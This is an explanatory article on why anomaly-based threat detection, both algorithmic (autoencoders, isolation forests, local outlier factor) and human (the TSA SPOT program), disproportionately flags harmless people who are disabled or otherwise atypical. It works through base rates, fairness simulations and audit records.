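# Why anomaly-based threat detection disproportionately flags atypical but harmless people

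## How does anomaly-based threat detection decide whom to flag?

Anomaly-based threat detection methods search for dangerous people by looking for unusual ones. Border agencies, police forces, airports, transport operators and examination bodies use versions of them. Some versions rely on software, and others on staff with a checklist. Critics object that these methods trouble a great many harmless people, and disproportionately those who are disabled, neurodivergent, culturally different or unusually dressed.

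In 2022, Alek Schott, a Houston man, made an overnight trip to Carrizo Springs, Texas. He slept at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, met a colleague in the morning and drove with her to a business meeting. US Border Patrol agents knew all this, and at their request sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, around San Antonio, pulled him over. The deputies held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes the program behind such stops. Cameras record licence plates far into the interior of the country, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route.

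In September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable, according to *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff's Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented Schott. The verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation the deputies had cited never took place and that the stop came from a county policy or custom, according to Putman's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (2026). Those grounds concern the stop, not whether it is sensible to find an overnight business trip suspicious, which depends on how the search itself works.

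### Lists, events and anomalies

The simplest way to look for a threat is to check people against a list of suspects, which can find only people whom somebody already suspects. A camera reads a license plate or a face, and software compares it with the list and alerts an officer if it matches. Customs and Border Protection, Border Patrol's parent agency, also uses its plate readers this way.

Event detection looks for a named thing, such as a fight, an abandoned bag or a stalled car, using a description or examples of it. Computer security has long used a form of it called signature detection, in which the defender decides in advance what an intrusion looks like and searches the logs for that pattern. Designers of video systems more often supply examples. UCF-Crime, a widely used collection, holds 1,900 surveillance videos. Half show ordinary scenes, and the rest show events such as arson,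 burglary, fighting and shoplifting.

Anomaly detection finds cases that differ from what is usual, without needing a description of the threat. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a paper on computer networks, defines it as treating whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect and "worthy of further investigation".

Researchers and vendors use these terms loosely. In *Video Anomaly Detection for Smart Surveillance*, Zhu, Chen and Sultani (2020) use "anomaly detection" both for systems that learn to recognize specific abnormal events and for systems that treat everything new as abnormal, though they remark that "novelty detection" would be a better name for the second kind. The difference matters to the person on camera. A system trained on footage of fights may mistake a hug for a fight, and a reviewer can see at once that it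 was wrong. A system trained only on what usually happens in a corridor may flag the same hug because people seldom hug there, and the flag is correct by the system's own standard.

Security organizations use anomaly detection because they have few examples of attacks to learn from. Attacks are rare, they take many forms, and cameras seldom record them, whereas ordinary footage is plentiful. Zhu and colleagues give this as the reason for training detectors on normal video alone. Writing about computer security, Axelsson adds that anomaly detection could catch new kinds of attack, as well as insiders who misuse their legitimate access, which is hard to define in a rule.

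In their review, Zhu and colleagues judged that detectors trained only on normal footage did not perform satisfactorily in complex real scenes. They described these detectors' advantage in spotting unseen kinds of threat as a belief among researchers, not an established finding.

### From features to a flag

Anomaly detectors all follow roughly the same steps, starting with the choice of features, the measurements that represent a person or event. For a driver, these might be the origin and destination of a trip, the road, the time of day and the hours between leaving and returning. Tau and Burke found that Border Patrol had stopped people for reasons such as using backcountry roads, driving a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. The choice of features determines the ways a person can look unusual. For example, a detector can pick up a limp if it receives walking speed,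 but not if it receives only routes and times.

The system then builds a model of what is normal, usually from past data that is assumed to be nearly all harmless. Border Patrol, for example, speaks of the "patterns of life" of vehicles. What counts as normal depends largely on the choice of data. A standard set of test videos from the University of California, San Diego shows campus paths where most people walk, and the training clips contain only walkers, so a cyclist on the same path counts as an anomaly. Zhu and colleagues use this case to argue that being new is different from being dangerous, since campus guards don't need an alarm for bicycles.

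The detector then compares each new case with the model and gives it an outlier score, a number for how unusual it is. No particular score separates unusual from suspicious, so somebody has to set a threshold above which the system flags a person. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more harmless people. The threshold often depends on how many people the staff can check. If they can search one traveller in a hundred, the threshold is set to flag the top 1% of scores, even on a day with no attackers. The share of a group that is flagged is the group's flag rate. One threshold can produce very different flag rates in different groups, and the proposed rule that these rates should match is called equal flag rates, or statistical parity.

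Last, an officer carries out secondary screening, the extra search or questioning that follows a flag. In Schott's case, this was the hour at the roadside. An anomaly flag is harder for an officer to act on than a match on a list, which identifies the person to look for, or an alert for an abandoned bag, which the officer can check by finding its owner. An unusual route gives the officer nothing in particular to confirm or rule out, so the search can spread to everything in the car. The driver is no better able to answer the flag. Tau and Burke could not establish how the Border Patrol algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

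### How three common detectors compute the score

Software can measure unusualness in many ways, including autoencoders, isolation forests and the local outlier factor. These methods differ considerably, but each treats a person or event as a point, meaning a row of numbers with one for each feature.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each point into a short code and then rebuilds the point from the code. Its designers train it on normal data until the rebuilt version comes close to the original. Because the code is too short to hold every detail, the network has to rely on regularities in the normal data, for instance that people who walk at a certain speed also take steps of a certain length. A point that breaks these regularities comes back distorted, and its outlier score is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. For example, if the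 features are scaled so that 0 is typical, a traveller's values might be 0.2, −0.1 and 3.0. If the network returns 0.2, 0.0 and 0.9, the score is 0 + 0.01 + 4.41, or 4.42, nearly all of it from the third feature. In video, the points are frames or short clips. Some systems instead predict the next frame from the earlier ones and score the difference between the predicted and recorded frames.

An isolation forest detects anomalies without a profile of what is normal. Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed it in *Isolation Forest* (2008), reasoning that anomalies are easy to separate from other data because they are few and different. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on a newer variant, describes the procedure. The algorithm takes a random sample of the data, picks a feature at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest. It cuts each part the same way until every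 point is alone or the cuts reach a set depth, and together these cuts form a tree. A point far from the others tends to have a wide gap beside it where a random cut is likely to fall, so it is usually isolated after few cuts. The number of cuts needed to isolate a point is its path length, which the detector averages over many trees, often a hundred.

The formula 2^(−L/c) turns the average path length, L, into a score between 0 and 1, where c is the path length expected for the sample size. In a sample of 256 points, c is about 10.2, so a point separated from the rest after an average of 4 cuts scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 cuts scores 0.44. Scores close to 1 are usually read as likely anomalies and scores well below 0.5 as ordinary points, as in *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022).

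The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The analyst chooses a number of neighbours, say 20. For every point, the algorithm finds the 20 nearest others and calculates density as the inverse of the average distance to them. (In the full definition, the distance to a neighbour never counts as shorter than that neighbour's distance to its own twentieth-nearest point, which prevents extreme values in tight clusters.) The algorithm then divides the average density around the neighbours by the density around the point. A result near 1 means that the point's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours' surroundings, and a result of 3 means that its neighbours' surroundings are three times as dense. Because the comparison is local, a driver who comes half an hour late may score high on a commuter road where thousands of cars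 pass within the same ten minutes, while the same delay makes no difference on a farm road with a few cars scattered across the day.

The same traveller can therefore be an outlier to one detector and unremarkable to another. Distortion, path length and density all measure only how a point sits among other points, so any link to danger has to come from outside the calculation.

### A human screener takes the same steps

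Anomaly-based detection doesn't need a computer. On 28 July 2005, three weeks after the 7 July bombings, David Mery walked into Southwark underground station in London. Officers surrounded him on the platform, handcuffed him and took his rucksack. According to Mery's account, reproduced in London SE1's *Why police closed Southwark station on 28 July*, they said they had stopped him because he had gone in without looking at the police at the entrance, and two other men had entered at about the same time. They said his jacket was "too warm for the season" and that he was carrying a bulky rucksack and kept it with him. They also said he had looked at people coming on to the platform, played with his phone and taken a paper from inside his jacket.

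Each reason on that list is an indicator, a behaviour or characteristic that screeners treat as a sign of threat. The indicators served as the features, the officers' sense of how passengers dress and behave in July as the model of normal, the accumulation of small oddities as the score, and the officers' judgement that there were enough of them as the threshold. In the secondary screening that followed, police closed the station, arrested Mery, searched his flat and released him on bail at 4.30 in the morning. They later dropped the case. In 2009 the Metropolitan Police paid him compensation and apologised for an unlawful arrest, according to London SE1's *Met admits "unlawful arrest" of innocent man at Southwark tube station*. Mery wrote in *What happened to David Mery* (2013) that, to his knowledge, no algorithm was involved; police officers watched him directly and then on the station's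 cameras.

Some of the indicators barely distinguish one person from another. Most people on a platform look at other passengers and handle their phones, yet Mery came under suspicion partly for looking at other passengers and not at the police. A screener using a written or mental checklist can add up common behaviors until the total seems unusual, and software with fixed features carries the same risk. The two traditions also overlap in practice. Airports have trained staff to score passengers against lists of this kind, and a former Border Patrol official described the plate-reader program to Tau and Burke as a more sophisticated version of the hunches that agents used to form in the field.

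### The assumption that rare means risky

Anomaly detection finds threats only if attackers are more common among unusual people than among people at large. For that to be true, attackers must do something that shows up in the chosen features and that few harmless people do.

The assumption can fail in two ways. One is that an unusual person can be harmless, which makes the flag a false alarm, as it was with Mery's jacket and Schott's trip. People depart from the norm for many reasons, such as illness, work, customs or a bad day, and almost none of the reasons concern violence.

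The detector also misses dangerous people who look ordinary. An attacker who knows or guesses which features it uses can avoid standing out, for example by dressing for the weather or taking the main road. Axelsson notes that if a system keeps learning, an attacker can gradually train it to treat his activities as normal. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both false alarms and misses, because lowering one raises the other. Only features that separate attackers from everyone else more sharply can reduce both, and a security body lacks such features when it has no examples of attackers to study.

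### Why most flags fall on harmless people

Even when unusual people are much more likely to be threats, nearly all the people flagged may be harmless because the base rate, the share of real threats among everyone screened, is so low. If 10 of 1,000,000 travellers are attackers, a detector that catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 8 attackers and 10,000 harmless people.

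| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

The detector flags about 10,008 people, and 8 of them are attackers. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are real threats, is therefore about 1 in 1,250. The detector is good, since an attacker is 80 times as likely as a harmless traveller to set it off. But only about 1 in 100,000 travellers is an attacker, so even after a flag raises the odds eightyfold, they are still low.

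Catching every attacker would barely help, because only 10 of about 10,010 flags, or 1 in 1,001, would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps far more. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 1 in 126 flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 125,000 harmless travellers.

In the classic paper on this problem, Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that 20 of the million records belong to an attack. If a detector caught every attack record and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, about two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If the same detector falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. These figures rest on assumed numbers, and Axelsson conceded that they fit some anomaly detectors less well, because a thief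 using a stolen account may leave traces over many records. Screening a traveller who passes a checkpoint once does not provide those repeated chances for detection.

He also considered how false alarms affect the people who answer them. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. If 1 in 1,250 flagged people is an attacker, an officer who conducts ten secondary screenings every working day would go about half a year, on average, between attackers. That officer may stop taking flags seriously, or may search harder to justify them.

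Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the detector, which helps in interpreting officials' accounts of such programs. If the same detector screened for smugglers who made up 1 in 100 people, instead of attackers who made up 1 in 100,000, it would flag 8,000 smugglers and 9,900 others, and almost half of its flags would be right. One former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that plate patterns led him to contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which ones looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure that rested on plate patterns alone. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, said after the empty search that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". All three statements are recollections rather than counts of stops, and base rates may well differ between roads. None of them applies to a search for attackers, who are far rarer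 than smugglers on any road.

The 1% in the worked example is also an average over all harmless travellers, and the false alarms need not fall on them evenly. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that outlier detectors may wrongly flag disabled people, for instance because someone who uses a screen reader takes an unusual amount of time over an online task. If it holds, being flagged repeatedly may matter as much as the false alarm rate, because a traveller can leave an odd coat at home next time but will get the same score for an odd gait at every checkpoint.

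## Why are small and varied groups flagged more often?

A detector can flag one group of harmless people many times as often as another, even without any data on disability, ethnicity or religion. This can happen because a group is small and differs from the majority on some feature, or because its members differ widely from one another. Neither is a sign of danger.

### One crowd and one bell curve

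Suppose that 100,000 people, none of them a threat, queue in front of a camera that measures how much each person moves. The operators scale the scores so that 98,000 of the people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of them between −1 and 1. The other 2,000 average 3, perhaps because they have tremors or tics. Their standard deviation is also 1, so they vary among themselves as much as everyone else does.

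The detector fits one bell curve to everyone. The smaller group makes up only 2% of the data, so it barely shifts the curve, and the mean is 0.06. The variance is 1 for the variation inside each group plus 0.98 × 0.02 × 3² for the gap between them, or 1.18 in total, which gives a standard deviation of 1.08. The detector flags anyone more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, meaning anyone above 2.77 or below −2.65.

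A typical member of the smaller group scores 3, so just being typical of that group puts a person above the threshold. The detector flags 59% of the group (1,181 people) and 0.7% of the majority (666 people). The smaller group is 2% of the crowd but receives 64% of the flags, all of which are false alarms.

The smaller group is flagged more often because the majority supplies nearly all the data that define normal. The gap between the groups is not enough on its own. If each group had 50,000 members, the same gap would move the mean to 1.5 and raise the standard deviation to 1.8, and the detector would flag about 0.13% of each.

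Raising the threshold makes the imbalance worse. At 3.5 standard deviations, the total falls from 1,847 flags to 407, but 392 of the remaining flags are in the smaller group because almost nobody in the majority scores that high. An operator might still reasonably report the lower total as an improvement.

The detector can also flag a group more often even when its average is the same as everyone else's. Suppose that the 2,000 people still average 0 but have a standard deviation of 2, so that some move much more than usual and others much less. The detector's line now falls at about 2.57 on either side of zero, and it flags 20% of the smaller group and 1% of the majority.

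| Smaller group (2% of the crowd) | Threshold, in standard deviations | Majority flagged | Smaller group flagged | Smaller group's share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 3, same spread | 2.5 | 666 (0.7%) | 1,181 (59%) | 64% |
| Average of 3, same spread | 3.5 | 15 (0.02%) | 392 (20%) | 96% |
| Same average, twice the spread | 2.5 | 986 (1%) | 396 (20%) | 29% |

These illustrative calculations use assumed values for the group sizes, the gap and the thresholds, not data from a real camera. They show how large a disparity can become when the detector works as its designers intended.

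Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) argue in *FairOD* that the problem comes from the purpose of outlier detection. A detector is built to find rare points, and members of a social minority are rare in the data whether or not they pose any risk. As the researchers shrank one of two groups in a simulation, its outlier scores and its share of flags relative to the other group rose.

Deleting the group label does little to prevent this, because other features carry the same information. A postcode, for example, can stand in for ethnicity. Each such feature also adds combinations in which the smaller group stands out.

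The imbalance also weakens security. Staff with time for 1,847 searches would spend 1,181 of them on 2% of the crowd. If attackers were equally common in both groups, 98% of them would belong to the majority, which would receive only about a third of the searches. Shekhar and colleagues add that an organisation may later train another system on its flagged cases, and that system would then direct even more searches at the same group.

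### What ordinary detectors did in simulations

Few systems rely on a single bell curve. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) tested the isolation forest, the local outlier factor, an autoencoder and a detector trained for fairness, which also flagged groups disproportionately. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people, with real threats making up the same share of each group, either 5% or 10%. Each person had fifteen features: five that differed between the groups but were unrelated to risk, five that reflected risk, and five that reflected neither.

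Ding and colleagues then damaged the data for one group in four ways. They removed members at random, removed only the group's real threats, made its measurements noisier, or gave some members randomly chosen characteristics of the other group, as if they were hiding who they were. Each detector flagged as many people as there were real threats. Because the two groups had started out equal, any difference in treatment had to come from the damage.

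| Damage to one group's data | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer members | Flags it much more | Flags it less | Flags it more |
| Fewer real threats | Lower precision for the group | Lower precision for the group | Lower precision for the group |
| Noisier measurements, threats scattered | More false alarms | More false alarms | More false alarms |
| Group broken into fragments | Slightly more false alarms | Far more false alarms | More false alarms |

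Removing members from a group showed the clearest difference between the methods. The isolation forest flagged the smaller group much more often, with more false alarms and lower precision, because its random cuts are more likely to fall in the wider gaps around the remaining members. The autoencoder made the same kind of error, but less severely. It is trained to minimise the total rebuilding error over everyone, and a few hundred people contribute little to that total, so it learns to rebuild their data badly.

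The local outlier factor instead flagged the smaller group less. It compares people only with their neighbours, and in a thinned-out group the neighbours are also thinly spread, so the group's real threats became hard to distinguish from its harmless members. Since the number of flags was fixed, more of them went to the larger group, whose harmless members received more false alarms. Whether a minority group is flagged more or less can therefore depend on the algorithm.

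The local outlier factor did worst when the smaller group broke into fragments. In one version of the test, it compared each person with 240 neighbours. Someone in a fragment of a few dozen people does not have 240 similar neighbours, so the detector also compares them with people in larger, denser clusters, which makes the fragment look sparse. As the group broke up further, the detector eventually stopped flagging anyone from the intact group. The isolation forest did better because it splits the data on one feature at a time, and splits on the risk features could still pick out the real threats.

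When Ding and colleagues raised one group's average on the risk features, as a biased measuring instrument might, the detectors' results stayed the same as long as the groups already lay well apart on other features. The whole cluster moved together, so its members stayed the same distance from one another. Both groups still had 1,000 members in this test, a much more favourable position than that of the 2,000 people in the imaginary crowd.

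Ding and colleagues argue that better data would not solve the problem, because the patterns produced by the damage in their simulations also occur in accurate data. Groups can differ in how widely their members vary, how many distinct subgroups they contain and how common real threats are. The researchers showed mathematically that an isolation forest tends to separate members of the more thinly spread group sooner, even when the groups are the same size and real threats are equally common in both. As a possible real case, they cite attempts by Google, Facebook and other companies in 2011 to block users with uncommon names, which the companies presumed were fake. African first names vary a great deal, so such a rule could block people whose names the companies had recorded accurately.

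Ding and colleagues tested only simulated data with simple shapes and one kind of damage at a time. Their results show that ordinary detectors can produce these disparities, and why, but not how large the disparities are at any checkpoint. The detectors also had an advantage in these tests, because the researchers knew which simulated people were threats and tuned each detector to find them as well as it could. A security agency with hardly any recorded attackers cannot do that.

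### Small oddities add up

A person can also be flagged without being far from the norm on any single feature, as David Mery was at Southwark station. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, analysed a system that checks 1,000 attributes, such as whether someone has visited a certain place or made a certain kind of payment. A harmless person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

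The system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000 attributes, no matter which 15. If an analyst instead named 15 attributes in advance, the chance of a harmless person matching all of them would be about 3 in 10³⁵. But a harmless person matches 5 of the 1,000 on average, since 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. The number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The chance of exactly j matches is therefore about e⁻⁵ × 5ʲ / j!, and adding this up for 15 and every higher number gives 0.0226%, or about 226 false alarms in a city of a million harmless people.

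The chance of being flagged rises steeply with the average number of matches. Suppose that members of some group have a 0.75% chance of matching each attribute instead of 0.5%, a difference too small to notice in any one attribute. They would average 7.5 matches instead of 5, and their chance of reaching 15 would rise to 1.03%, about 45 times the ordinary rate. If such people made up 2% of the city, they would account for about 205 false alarms, and the other 980,000 residents for about 222.

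A stricter threshold again widens the ratio between the two groups. Raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 would reduce false alarms to about 0.35 per million among ordinary residents and about 111 per million in the group with more matches, roughly 320 times as many.

Pollanen focuses mainly on groups that match more often because the authorities watch them more closely. In one worked example, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 residents each, and heavier surveillance makes a chance match four times as likely in one as in the other. With 100 attributes and a threshold of three matches, the lightly watched neighbourhood has about 1,400 false alarms and the heavily watched one about 32,300, or 23 times as many. This can happen even if the residents of both neighbourhoods behave the same way, because more cameras on a street create more chances of a match.

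The model assumes that matches are independent, but for some people they are not. Parkinson's disease can cause a tremor, a stiff posture, slow steps and a face that moves little, so a checklist that lists these separately counts one illness four times. If a condition or way of life always produces 5 of the 15 matches needed for a flag in Pollanen's system, the person needs only 10 more by chance, and the probability of a flag rises from 0.0226% to about 3%.

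Pollanen also built a small screening system from US census records of 30,162 people, using 15 attributes such as being self-employed, being foreign-born or holding a graduate degree. Asian and Pacific Islander men were 2% of the people but received 5% of the flags when the threshold was five matches and 17% when it was eight. Black women were 4.6% of the people and received no flags at the threshold of eight. So the pattern depended on which attributes were on the list and did not simply follow social disadvantage.

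That exercise illustrates the arithmetic on real records, but it is weak evidence about security screening. Nobody treats a graduate degree as a sign of threat, and only about 94 people reached eight matches, so the 17% is about 16 men. Pollanen did not test the model on any operational surveillance system, because data from such systems are usually secret or proprietary.

### Why the same people are stopped again and again

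A flag rate doesn't show how the flags are distributed among individuals. If a checkpoint wrongly flags 1% of harmless travellers, independently and at random on each trip, someone who passes through 20 times has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of being stopped at least once. If the detector instead responds to a lasting trait, such as a limp or a tremor, that puts 1% of travellers over the threshold, it stops those same people on all 20 trips and never stops the others.

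The two checkpoints would look identical in a report that gave only totals. If 100,000 harmless people each made 20 trips, each checkpoint would produce about 20,000 false alarms. If the errors were independent, about 18,200 people would be stopped at least once, and only about 100 would be stopped three times or more. If the errors came from lasting traits, the same 1,000 people would be stopped on all 20 trips. An auditor could tell the checkpoints apart only by linking each traveller's records.

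In the imaginary crowd, the 59% flag rate for the smaller group could mean that the same 1,181 people set off the detector every day and the other 819 never do, or that everyone in the group sets it off on about 12 days in 20. Real cases probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Guo and colleagues point out that the timing of medication can change tremor and other motor symptoms within a day or from one day to the next, so a person may be flagged in the morning but not in the afternoon.

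Persistent traits also make rechecking, the usual remedy for false alarms, less effective. If two checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless people and their errors are independent, both will flag only 1 harmless person in 10,000. But if both respond to the same unusual gait, a person flagged by one is likely to be flagged by the other. An officer may then take the second flag as confirmation, although it adds little information.

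The same applies across institutions. A person with a tremor may encounter one detector at an airport, another at a railway station and a third in an online exam, each run by an organisation that sees only its own flags. inclusivedesign.ca, a website of the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Canada, lists this among the risks that AI poses to disabled people, because small decisions repeated at many points of contact can build up into significant harm. The site does not measure how often this happens. The calculations here also describe only hypothetical systems, and counting repeated stops would require records that follow individuals.

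### Disability is many small groups

Disabled people seldom form a single cluster like the smaller group in the two-group example. Guo and colleagues describe disability as having a "long tail" of many conditions that each affect few people, and they note that one person may have several. Different conditions can also trigger the same detector for unrelated reasons. A person may be slow at an online task because of dyslexia, because a motor condition makes precise movements difficult, or because they operate the computer through a single switch.

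As a result, disabled people can be individually unusual even when their group's average is ordinary. Suppose that half of the 2,000 people in the crowd move much more than usual, averaging 3, and the other half much less, averaging −3, perhaps because of stiffness. The group's average is 0, the same as everyone else's, but the detector flags 61% of them. An auditor who compared the average movement of disabled and non-disabled people would find no difference, and a designer who adjusted the detector for the average disabled person would change nothing.

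Guo and colleagues also warn that including disabled people in the training data may not be enough, since current techniques may still treat them as outliers, and that overall accuracy figures hide poor results for small groups. They offered much of this as hypotheses for others to test. More recent writing supports the general picture but does not measure false alarms. In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), the disability rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening cites a judgement that disability is the most varied of the characteristics that the UK's Equality Act protects. Duell-Piening argues that representative data may be practically impossible to obtain for some groups, because the subgroups are small and highly varied and people may have good reasons not to disclose a disability.

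Small numbers also make the harm hard to prove. If only 20 people with a particular condition pass through a checkpoint in a day, and a detector wrongly flags them at a rate of 5% when the general rate is 1%, it will flag one of them on average. But even at the general rate, there would be an 18% chance of at least one flag among the 20, so a single day's figures could not establish that the detector treats them differently. The Inclusive Design Research Centre notes on its site, inclusivedesign.ca, that people often dismiss harms to disabled people as anecdotal or statistically insignificant for this kind of reason. Pooling many conditions would give an auditor larger numbers, but it could also hide a detector that is fair to most of the groups and very unfair to a few.

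Jutta Treviranus, who works on inclusive design at OCAD University in Toronto, explains in *We Count*, a talk from the COVID-19 pandemic, that the usual test for bias compares a clearly bounded group with everyone else. Disabled people have in common their distance from the mean, but they share no feature in the data that could draw such a boundary.

Treviranus pictures human needs as a "starburst", with about 80% of the points crowded into the central 20% of the space and the remaining 20% scattered across the rest. In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, she explains that the picture comes from several decades of asking people what they need to thrive and participate fully. The points are further apart towards the edge, so a detector trained on such data would learn the centre well but have few examples near any given point at the edge. The proportions describe the answers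 she collected about needs, and movements or travel habits may be distributed differently.

Treviranus also recalls testing several models in 2015 that guide automated vehicles through intersections, using the case of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards. Every model would have driven on and hit her. The developers asked Treviranus to come back when the models had seen more people in wheelchairs. When she did, they made the same choice with greater confidence, because they had learned from the added examples that wheelchairs move forwards. These models predicted movement rather than detecting threats, and the account is one person's recollection of models she does not name. But the friend would face the same difficulty with a threat detector that had learned how wheelchair users normally move, because her way of moving is unusual even among them.

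## What happened when airports screened passengers by their behaviour?

A national program in American airports, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), used the same reasoning that led police to David Mery at Southwark. Between 2007 and 2017, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, employed thousands of officers to watch travellers for signs of stress, fear or deception. Auditors, journalists and a lawsuit later made many of the program's records public, including how many people officers stopped and what they found. The records do not show which harmless people officers stopped most.

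The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, described SPOT as anomaly detection. Its *Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques Report* (2010) to Congress describes training officers to "identify anomalous behaviors that deviate from an established environmental baseline". The baseline was whatever passengers ordinarily did at that checkpoint, and officers judged it by eye.

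### How officers scored passengers

The TSA began testing behaviour-based screening in 2003 at Boston's Logan airport, drawing partly on the methods of El Al, Israel's national airline. It trained officers with a half-day course adapted from one for the Massachusetts State Police. In 2004 it extended the tests to Providence, Rhode Island, and Portland, Maine. The TSA's security director at Logan said the test there was meant to explore the program's potential, not to validate it, according to GAO (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The TSA considered the tests a success, in part because officers in Providence found two people with illegal drugs.

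National deployment began in November 2006, early in fiscal year 2007, with 644 officers at 42 airports. By fiscal 2012 about 3,000 officers worked at 176 airports. Annual spending was $21 million in fiscal 2007 and about $200 million from fiscal 2010 onwards, and the total had reached about $900 million by 2012, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013).

Officers trained for four days in a classroom and three on the job. They memorised a list of indicators and the points for each, then worked in pairs along the queue, with about 30 seconds to assess each passenger. Each officer added up the points mentally. Both had to agree that the passenger had passed the threshold, but they did not need to have noticed the same things. Officers could also chat to a passenger in the queue, and in most cases the conversation settled their doubts.

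A passenger whose score stayed above the threshold went to secondary screening, which took 13 minutes on average. Officers patted the passenger down, searched the bags, checked the travel documents and asked questions in what the TSA called "casual conversation". If the score then rose past a higher threshold, or if officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police, who could question, release or arrest the passenger.

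The TSA kept the list secret until The Intercept (2015), an American news site, published a leaked copy. Appearing to be in disguise was worth three points. Fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms were worth one point each, and a rigid posture or a "cold penetrating stare" was worth two, according to a summary by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Arriving late for a flight, exaggerated yawning, "wearing improper attire" and rubbing one's hands together also counted. Officers deducted points from passengers who were older or travelling with family, as The Week's *Here's what the TSA looks for when trying to spot a terrorist* noted, so a young person travelling alone was at a disadvantage.

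The list penalised both extremes of several behaviours. A passenger could gain points for gazing down or for constantly looking at others, for avoiding eye contact or for staring, and for vague answers or for overly specific ones. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigned against the program, describes these pairs in *Bad Trip* (2017) as traps in which a traveller looks deceptive whatever they do. An anomaly detector that flags both ends of a bell curve produces the same pattern, which most affects people whose ordinary manner varies more than the majority's.

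The TSA set the point values using its professional judgement, after consulting police and other experts. Paul Ekman, a psychologist whose research on emotion the TSA had cited in support of its indicators, told GAO it was unclear whether the scoring could work in an airport, because nobody had done credible research to validate it. The TSA replied that points made the process more objective, and argued in a report to Congress that fixed criteria would limit racial and ethnic bias. This is a serious argument, since officers without a list have only hunches, but it depends on officers reading the indicators the same way and on the indicators being related to danger.

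### What the searches found

GAO analysed SPOT's records for 2004 to 2008 from every airport with the program, and later records from 49 airports that the TSA considered at high risk of attack.

| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal 2011 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers sent to secondary screening | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Passengers then referred to police | 14,104 | about 8,700 |
| Arrests | 1,083 | 365 |
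| Arrests as a share of those screened | 0.7% | 0.6% |

About 2 billion passengers boarded at SPOT airports in the earlier period, and officers selected roughly 1 in 13,000 of them. More than 99% of the people they selected left without an arrest. The searches in the second period took 13 minutes each, or about 13,000 hours in total.

Most of the 1,083 arrests had little to do with aviation. There were 427 for being in the country illegally, 209 for outstanding warrants, 166 for fraudulent documents and 125 for suspected drugs. Others were for drunkenness, theft and domestic violence. TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism among the people with warrants or false documents. They told GAO that they did not know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

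The program's best-known catch came in 2008, when officers in Orlando picked out an Army veteran who was trying to check in luggage containing pipe-bomb materials. Lawrence Journal-World's *Behavior screening an inexact science* called the arrest a rarity among the more than 104,000 travellers who had undergone extra screening by then. The TSA also pointed to passengers with large amounts of undeclared or unexplained cash, which might have funded crime. By February 2013 air marshals had made 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies for possible links to terrorism, but those agencies seldom if ever told the TSA what they found.

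Counting arrests therefore overstates how well behaviour detection finds terrorists. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, objected in 2008 that studies of behaviour detection treated catching drug smugglers and people with warrants as if it were catching terrorists. The two groups differ in base rate, as noted earlier, and may also differ in behaviour. Someone with drugs in a bag fears being searched, while a person travelling to a training camp with nothing illegal may have no reason to be nervous at the checkpoint.

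GAO found some evidence that SPOT had missed terrorists. At least 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots had passed through eight SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. One flew from Newark to Pakistan to train for an attack on the New York subway, and later pleaded guilty to supporting al-Qaeda. These cases cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows whether an officer watched these travellers or what they did in the queue, and some were not planning to attack the flight they boarded. GAO suggested studying checkpoint video of such people to learn how terrorists behave, but the TSA concluded in 2012 that most checkpoints had too few well-placed cameras and that the image quality was too poor.

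### The same passenger, a different officer

A threshold is of little use if officers score passengers differently. GAO compared 2,199 officers at the 49 airports and found that their referrals ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours spent watching passengers. At least 76 officers had no part in any referral in two years. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret some of the behaviours differently. Officials at TSA headquarters agreed that some definitions were subjective and said they were working on them.

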